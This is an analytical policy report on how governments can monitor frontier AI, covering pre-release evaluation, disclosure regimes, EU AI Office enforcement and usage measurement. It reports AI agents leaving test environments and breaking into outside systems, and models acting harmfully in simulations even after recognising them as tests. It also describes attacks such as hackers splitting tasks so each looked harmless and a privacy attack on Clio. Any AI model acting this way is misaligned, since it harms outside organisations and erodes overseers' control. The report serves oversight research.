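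The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from about 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better. At the upper end, the models would have nearly doubled the number of people who finished. The trial also tested novices, so it cannot show how much a trained biologist would gain. Its models date from mid-2025, which makes the result poor evidence about the models of December 2026.

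A model could answer difficult questions about laboratory work without enabling most beginners to do that work, so a government that relied only on test scores would probably have overestimated the danger at the time.

Medical advice shows a similar gap. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. The researchers also tried replacing the human users with simulated patients, which a developer could easily do before release, but this did not predict the failures they saw with real people. The participants were acting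 out written scenarios, though, so people who are actually ill might take more care, or panic.

In both experiments, the result depended on a person, who had to do lab work or describe symptoms. An agent can attack a computer without such help. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that abilities its models had shown in cybersecurity tests also worked against real systems. Tests of ability may therefore overestimate what people can do with a model's advice but more accurately measure what an agent can do by itself.

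Predicting what an agent will do is harder than measuring what it can do. Anthropic examines its models for dangerous behaviour before release, and it admits that these checks "did not warn us" about the problem behind its break-ins. One possible reason is that the behaviour was rare. Of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, six ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If each run had the same independent chance p of ending that way, the chance of seeing at least one break-in in n runs would be:

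1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 runs this gives about 4%. A developer would need around 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a single case.

But the runs did not all carry the same risk. Four of the six break-ins happened in one exercise, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Anthropic later built a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, with a faulty test environment and no permitted way to complete the task. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Ten runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem, but Anthropic had never tried an exercise of this kind. It had lacked the idea for such a test more than the computing power to run it, so government testers could help by contributing situations that the developer has not thought of.

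The new simulation does not reliably predict real-world behavior either. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of attempts, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are also becoming harder to oversee.

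Tests before release can therefore overestimate or underestimate risk. The biology tests overestimated how useful models were to an amateur, and Anthropic's checks overestimated how safe its models were. Adding a safety margin to every score would correct only the underestimates of risk and would make the overestimates worse.

### What would settle the question

The break-ins have shown that a model can harm outsiders before its release. It is still unclear how serious that harm can become or how often it happens. The known cases come from a few companies, which searched their records in different ways, and Google confirmed its result only when a journalist asked. The number of cases found also depends on how thoroughly each company searched. Anthropic has disclosed more detail than most, partly because it searched 481 million records.

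To compare incidents before and after release fairly, every large developer would need to keep logs of training, testing and internal use, and search them using the same definition of an incident. Outside investigators would have to check a sample from dates the developer did not choose. Officials could then compare the number and severity of incidents per million hours of agents' work before and after release. If a year of these records showed that properly sealed environments had stopped nearly all the break-ins, the case for waiting until release would be much stronger, at least for accidents of this kind. It would still not cover a discovery like the one in cryptography, which is dangerous even if the model that made it never leaves its environment.

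Researchers could test the value of evaluation more directly. Before releasing a model, a developer would record its predictions, such as how often agents would exceed their permissions or how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory. Six months later, researchers would measure the same things with people and agents doing real work. If a developer's forecasts repeatedly proved accurate, officials would have reason to trust its next evaluation; if its record was poor, they would have reason to watch the model more closely in use.

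The legal dispute needs a court ruling or a change in the law. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December and may open formal investigations. If the Commission fined a developer over a model that had never gone on sale, the developer could challenge the fine in the EU's courts, and the judges would have to decide what "prior to their being placed on the market" excludes. Lawmakers could act sooner by stating that the exclusion for testing ends when a model enters a computer system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

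## Will developers tell governments enough without being compelled?

Even if the AI Act covers a model from the first day of training, the AI Office has to find out what happened during training, and the developer holds nearly all the records. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether developers will volunteer this information. It told the Commission about its part in the Hugging Face break-in before it told the public, but four months after its agents entered RubyGems, it had filed no formal report on that case.

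Governments can get at a developer's information by several routes, which the table lists from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Route | What an authority can learn | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Safety policies and test results that anybody can read | What to publish, and when |
| Voluntary briefings | Plans and problems the company would rather not publish | Whom to tell, and how much |
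| Testing by agreement | What the model can do in an official's hands | Which version to share, for how long, and whether to wait for the results |
| Reports required by law | The facts on a fixed list | How to interpret the list's definitions |
| Requests for information | Answers to an official's own questions | Which records to search, and how to word the answers |
| Compelled access to the model | How the model behaves in tests the developer did not choose | What officials see of the company around the model |
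| Inspection | Original logs, test environments and staff | Little, except what it recorded in the first place |

Britain relies on developers to publish information, give briefings and agree to testing. Some American states require reports, and the EU can compel access to a model.

### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies' openness that researchers have repeated over several years. They choose 100 pieces of information that a company could publish, such as the energy it used in training. They then gather what each company has disclosed, score it and let the company contest the result. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then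 fell to 40.69 in 2025.

The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators in 2025. They added questions about usage data and monitoring, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less than before. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, they had to collect the information themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

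These changes probably explain only part of the fall. Without xAI and Midjourney, the 2025 average would still have been about 45.5. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell between 2024 and 2025, by an average of 15.5 points. Amazon lost the least, 2 points, and Mistral the most, 37. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, which no change of indicators can explain.

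The 2024 peak came when the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. The request evidently had some effect despite having no legal force, but the effect didn't last.

A company may tell a government in confidence what it won't tell the public, and the index cannot measure that. But companies publicly disclosed least about their training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models, all of which a monitoring authority would want to know. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics.

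A developer that promises to publish safety information still has some control over when it does so. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and people used it for about three weeks before Google published its first safety document on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

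California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company writes its own framework and so has a reason to keep it vague. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when strong cyber abilities came with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

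### Testing by agreement

Officials can learn more by testing a model than by reading about it. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and some have given it extensive access. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the access it had given the institute to test its safeguards against biological misuse included prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some refusals removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

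OpenAI gave a similar account of work with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In August 2024, under an earlier name, CAISI had signed agreements that gave it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after release.

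This work probably went so well because both sides gained from it. OpenAI got expert testers, and officials saw safeguards that no reporting law mentions. The agreements are weaker when the two sides' interests diverge. The British institute does not certify models as safe and cannot delay a release. If a developer gives it three days with an early version and then sells a later version, the institute can complain, but the developer can respond by offering less access next time.

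A government outside the agreements may have to wait. According to the American broadcaster KFGO, the European Commission said in May 2026 that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, and that it had had good exchanges with Anthropic but could not yet speculate about access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, including private organisations. Anthropic had a reason to be careful, since each additional user of a model with strong hacking abilities is another possible source of a leak.

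The AI Office is now considering a much deeper form of access. In a *Call for participants* (European Commission, 2026) published on 27 November, it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators would work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They might see models the company uses only internally, its monitoring systems and its records of incidents.

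The call also asks how evaluators could widen an assessment once it has begun, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact the evaluators' report. In the Hugging Face case, evaluators with the right to look beyond the one week OpenAI chose could have investigated the earlier warnings too.

### Laws that require reports

The United States briefly had a national reporting rule. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply. It required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly but never completed it.

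Since then, states have created most of the legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is in force, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
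| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents that occupied the German wiki injured nobody. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wants legislators to expand them, because a company can abandon a voluntary scheme.

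Congress has several proposals before it. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). The department would still need to learn of the danger in time to act.

Anthropic has also been circulating a bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Neither Anthropic's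 draft nor a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had become law by early December.

If Congress overrode state laws before it had a working federal reporting system, officials could know less than they do now. Anthropic's draft would also put the burden of proof on the government, which would need evidence about the model to convince a judge that a catastrophe is imminent. The developer would hold most of that evidence.

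### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's powers over developers took effect on 2 August 2026, but it prefers to start with informal talks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these "technical compliance dialogues", in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces risks, as the European Commission's first choice. The AI Office held them throughout the year before its powers began, and it can use those powers when the talks are not enough.

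The AI Office can then send a formal request for documents or information. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, the request may cover only "strictly necessary" items from a developer's technical file. This limit protects trade secrets, but it also means that officials must suspect a problem before they can ask for evidence of it. If the AI Office had sent OpenAI a request in June, for example, it would have had no reason to ask about a dormant German wiki.

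If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can demand access to the model to evaluate it. It can also demand access to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It may use an API or ask for deeper access, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. Under Article 92, it may first hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

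After that, the AI Office can require the developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit is €600 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns clients that an inaccurate answer or a refusal to give access can itself lead to a fine.

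The Act still has gaps. Developers of models that were on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's chapter on models does not expressly let the AI Office enter a developer's premises, so its staff may have to accept the company's word about which logs exist. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer threatened with a market restriction can say it has shut the model down and is using another. An order to withdraw a model also achieves little if the developer never meant to sell it.

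The AI Office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reported in the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

The Code of Practice adds promises that the Act does not spell out. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models, normally before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

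Developers that sign the code can still be honestly unsure which incidents to report. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, and that it was working on one with government agencies (Euronews, 2026). A developer that writes the standard also decides, at first, which cases it may keep to itself.

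### The first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that requests had gone out that week. The Commission announced them on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

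Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

News reports say that more than 30 companies received requests, but this number seems to combine two sets of questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives it as the total for questions about safety, security and training. Euractiv gives it for the copyright questions, which went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The safety questions went to some of the most advanced developers, and Virkkunen said that the Commission had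 left out others because it had been in close contact with them for months.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins themselves, as the German news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On the same day the AI Office's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as the first test of the AI Act's limits. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites the Euronews report.

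That judgment is important evidence about voluntary disclosure, but it comes from Euronews, not a published decision. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen spoke of requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", and Constantin notes that she named no company. The August requests covered the same topics, so some reports may have merged the two rounds. By December a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that both companies had received requests.

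The October requests sought more detail on the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited by Stanciuc. If the Commission still had to ask such a basic question more than two months after the companies' first public disclosures, the voluntary documents probably did not include the answer.

Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations in December or January. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the research exemption. A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law, and a developer that ignores one is not fined immediately. Euractiv explains that the Commission can send a second request and then fine a company that still doesn't answer. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI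 risk, wrote that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

### What insiders can add

An employee can tell an authority what to ask. The AI Office has a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with developers report possible violations securely, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Someone could have used it in May to tell officials to ask about RubyGems. But many of the people who know most about the leading models work in California under American contracts, and EU protection against retaliation may not help them.

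California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks when they report a violation of the Act or a specific danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. An engineer outside the safety team who notices something strange has less protection under this law.

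Employees also notice how a company has treated others. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Korbak as saying that the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns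 or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could give an evaluator information restricted by company policy because he thought the evaluator needed it. To judge the case, an investigator would need to know what the three shared, what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed, and whether OpenAI had fired people for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

The dismissals could make staff at other developers and at the company more cautious, whoever is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. METR is a private organisation, so it is not one of the recipients that California's law names for reports. Employees at any developer who work with outside evaluators could now reasonably decide to share only what a manager has approved. Evaluators would then learn less, even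 if their agreements with developers stayed the same. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting good-faith disclosures to evaluators that the developer has engaged.

### Does compulsion make developers say less?

Critics of compulsion worry that legal demands produce careful answers that reveal little. A safety researcher giving a voluntary briefing can say that something odd happened in May and that nobody understands it yet. A formal reply goes through lawyers, who know that a wrong answer can lead to a fine and may remove anything unconfirmed. Officials then get a more accurate account, but it arrives later and leaves out the early warning. A developer may also write down less in the first place.

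American aviation partly supports this view. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration began inviting pilots to report their own mistakes in return for leniency, but many distrusted a body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the next year. However, the scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and operators must still report accidents to investigators. Pilots also have a stronger personal reason to report faults than a company has to report an embarrassing test result, because their own safety depends on the planes they fly.

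Voluntary disclosure is least reliable when it could harm the developer. Admitting to a break-in can bring lawsuits, delay a product and help a rival, while publishing a good test result carries almost no risk. OpenAI and Google acknowledged several incidents in 2026 only when researchers or journalists raised them. The Next Web reports that Reuters found OpenAI's leaders had known about the German wiki for weeks before they said anything. Anthropic did better without a legal order, but it began searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure.

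The EU's experience so far suggests that formal powers and informal talks can coexist. Virkkunen says that the Commission did not send some companies a request because they had already been open with it. If so, developers have an incentive to talk early, because the Commission can compel those that do not. But this is the Commission's own account, and companies may become more guarded if it imposes its first fine.

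On the present evidence, governments need to compel developers to disclose facts that can be requested in a clear question, such as whether an agent left its test environment, when it did, and which organisations it reached. They should not expect compulsion to make developers share hunches or report near-misses. A body that cannot fine anyone, such as the UK AI Security Institute or ENISA, could take confidential reports of those, much as NASA does from pilots.

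The AI Office can test this directly with the October requests, because it now has both the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hand over and their formal replies about the same events. It could count the important facts that appear only in the replies, such as an earlier alert or another victim. Compulsion would have added little except delay if there were none, but if there were many, officials relying on the voluntary documents would have known less than they thought. The Commission could publish the count without revealing any trade secrets.

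Authorities could also estimate how many incidents developers never report. Suppose that developers report 20 incidents in a year, while outside researchers independently discover 10, of which 4 are also among the reported cases. Developers have then reported 40% of the incidents that researchers found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total would be:

20 ÷ 0.4 = 50

That would leave 30 incidents unreported, including 24 that nobody outside the companies had found. The estimate assumes that developers are no more likely to report the incidents researchers notice than any others. But a dramatic break-in is both easier to discover and harder to conceal, so the true total would probably be higher. Inspectors could get a better figure by searching a random sample of the developers' logs, which no authority yet does routinely.

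## Can governments see how models are used?

An authority with the right powers can demand a developer's test results. Finding out how many hospitals rely on one model, or what patients ask it, is harder because most of that information is in the private logs of hosts and product companies. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, found that developers collect some information about use but generally do not share it, even as totals. Governments therefore rely on surveys, developers' own studies, conversations that users donate, and answers that regulators demand.

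### Asking businesses and workers

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since 2023. It splits a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and every two weeks asks the businesses in one group whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. In early May, the share was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail.

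The wording of the question greatly affects the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out a factory that used it only to write advertisements. It now asks about AI used in any business function. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, puts the national rate at 10% in September under the old question and 17.3% in November under the new one. Most of this rise came from the new wording, so an official who overlooked the change would have overestimated the growth in AI use.

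Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the bureau's survey with two others from the end of 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | Businesses, most of them small | 18% of firms use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | 41% of workers use generative AI at work |
| Atlanta Federal Reserve's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | 78% of workers are at firms that use AI |

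These figures measure different things. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and large firms use AI more. Allen thinks such differences in who is counted probably explain most of the gap.

The bureau's own data suggest that weighting firms by employment, as the Atlanta survey does, explains only part of the gap between the two surveys. About one business in ten answered the bureau's longer set of AI questions, which yielded about 117,000 replies. According to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), weighting by employment raised the rate of AI use from 18% to 32%. That is still 46 percentage points below the Atlanta figure, though both now estimate the share of workers at firms using AI. The wording of the questions probably accounts for some of the difference. Allen also suggests that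 executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

The low response rate could also skew the estimate. If firms that use AI were 1.5 times as likely to reply as other firms, a measured rate of 18% would mean a true rate of about 13%. Changes over time are more reliable than the level, provided the question and the kind of firm that replies stay the same.

Officials can use surveys to learn what firms use AI for. Bonney and colleagues found that 52% of firms that used AI used it for sales and marketing. But the published results do not identify the models, and few people would admit to a crime in a questionnaire. Surveys can, however, reach firms that run open-weight models on their own servers, where their use does not appear in any developer's logs.

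### What developers learn from their own logs

In September 2025 OpenAI and academic economists published a study of ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users. Software sorted more than a million conversations by topic, so the researchers did not have to read them. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. About 2% were about relationships or personal reflection.

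The study left out business accounts, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, and users who gave their age as under 18. Because of the last exclusion, a minister could not have used the study to learn about children's use of chatbots.

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had described a way to analyse conversations without human readers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains the system step by step. Suppose a man asks Claude to help him complain to his landlord about mould, and mentions his name, street and asthma.

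1. A language model summarises the conversation, for example as "writing a complaint about housing repairs". Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Clio also records simple facts, such as the language and the number of messages.
2. Software turns the summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A method called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of a set number of centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
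3. Clio deletes any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details. Another check by a model removes any group whose description still contains them.
5. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start at "housing" and work down to "complaints about repairs".

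Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of results from 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a host could afford to run Clio every month.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy protection is not mathematically guaranteed. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum group size. Somebody who knew roughly what the tenant had discussed could open many accounts and send 49 similar chats, so that the group containing the tenant's chat reached the minimum. Only the models' instructions and checks would then keep the tenant's details out of the description. An attacker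 would need to see the results, so this matters to a government that plans to publish them.

Anthropic's safety staff also use Clio to look for misuse. For this work, they switch off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and they can trace the results to individual accounts. With these settings, they found a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. A government that could run Clio this way could trace use to individual accounts, which it could not do with Clio's usual statistics alone, and civil-liberties groups would have good reason to object to that access.

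Clio later became the basis of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. The original study left out business customers and could not compare usage between places. By September 2025 the index covered both, and it found that business customers delegated a task to Claude, instead of working through it with the model, in 77% of uses by their software. Anthropic expanded the coverage voluntarily and could reduce it again.

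Results from different companies are also hard to compare. In June 2025 Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional support, advice or companionship, slightly more than OpenAI's figure. The two companies defined their categories differently, so the figures don't show which chatbot people use more for these purposes. An authority could get comparable figures by giving every host the same categories and the same test conversations to sort.

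### Donated conversations

For WildChat, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations collected and published. Other researchers can read the roughly one million conversations word for word and see how a conversation goes wrong, which they cannot do with a company's statistics.

The volunteers are not typical, though. Tamkin and colleagues compared WildChat with Claude's traffic and found that WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators. Another public collection, LMSYS-1M-Chat, contained more attempts to test what models could do.

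In November 2025 the *Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through shared links. About one in ten involved the user's emotions, compared with the 2% of messages that OpenAI had classified as relationships and personal reflection. Different definitions explain some of the gap, and people may also be more likely to share memorable conversations. Such collections can show that a problem exists, but not reliably how common it is.

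### Orders to chatbot companies

Regulators can demand information that companies do not publish. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 but did not publish its report until September 2024. If the chatbot study takes as long, a company could replace its model several times before the report is published.

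An order for information also gets a regulator only what the company has already measured, unless the regulator can require new measurements. Officials can learn some facts without logs. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because the service had lacked any system for checking users' ages, which an official could discover by opening an account.

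The EU's power to inspect a product depends on who made it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, puts the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The regulation also covers AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can order access to these systems, make the company keep records, and enter its premises in the EU to copy data.

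A national authority, rather than the AI Office, would generally oversee a product like Magic Notes, in which one company builds on another's model. The AI Office also cannot enter an office in California, and it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. The new powers are therefore better suited to investigating a suspected breach than to regularly measuring how people use chatbots.

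### Why random checks miss rare misuse

Suppose an authority does get access to a host's logs, and one conversation in a million helps somebody plan a serious attack. Inspectors read 10,000 conversations chosen at random. The formula for seeing a rare break-in in repeated tests also applies here:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The inspectors have a 99% chance of finding nothing. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, they would have to read about 3 million conversations. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work for one person. If the host handles a billion conversations a month, about 1,000 of them are cases, and inspectors who read 3 million would expect to find three.

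Three cases are also too few to show a trend. If misuse doubled the next year, a second sample of the same size would contain six cases on average, but a rise from three to six could easily happen by chance. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the inspectors would need around 100 cases, which would require a sample of around 100 million conversations.

Sampling works much better for more common problems. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 of them. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was over a million people a week.

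Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A computer can read every conversation, but Clio's published results leave out small groups of conversations by design. To find a single case, a host needs a filter that checks each conversation separately. Governments therefore depend on the host's filters and on its willingness to report what they catch.

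In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, closed the accounts, and informed the authorities and the affected organisations. An inspector reading 10,000 random conversations would almost certainly have missed the attack.

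Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's filters often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes. The filters also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or were discussing monsters in *Dungeons & Dragons*. The researchers judged the filters against scores from another Anthropic model, so they would have missed any error common to both.

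### Who has to report an incident

A duty to report incidents spares officials from searching logs, but somebody has to notice the harm and connect it with AI. Under *Article 73* of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link or finds one reasonably likely, and no later than these deadlines, which generally run from the day the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

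| Event | Latest deadline |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to act and must notify the Commission immediately. Reports on systems that the AI Office supervises go to that office.

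Most of this will have little practical effect for some time. The July amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the chapter that contains the reporting duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the duty as having applied to some AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the article that determines which of those products are high-risk does not yet apply to them, so a manufacturer could argue that it has nothing to report.

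Older systems may be exempt from reporting for longer. Suppose a company launches a recruitment tool in 2026, and in 2028 an employer discovers that it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The company has to report this only if it has significantly changed the tool's design since December 2027. How many older systems are exempt will depend heavily on whether a new underlying model counts as such a change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

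The definition of a serious incident is also open to dispute. The law required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, and it released a draft nearly eight weeks after that deadline (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that the Act leaves important terms vague or undefined.

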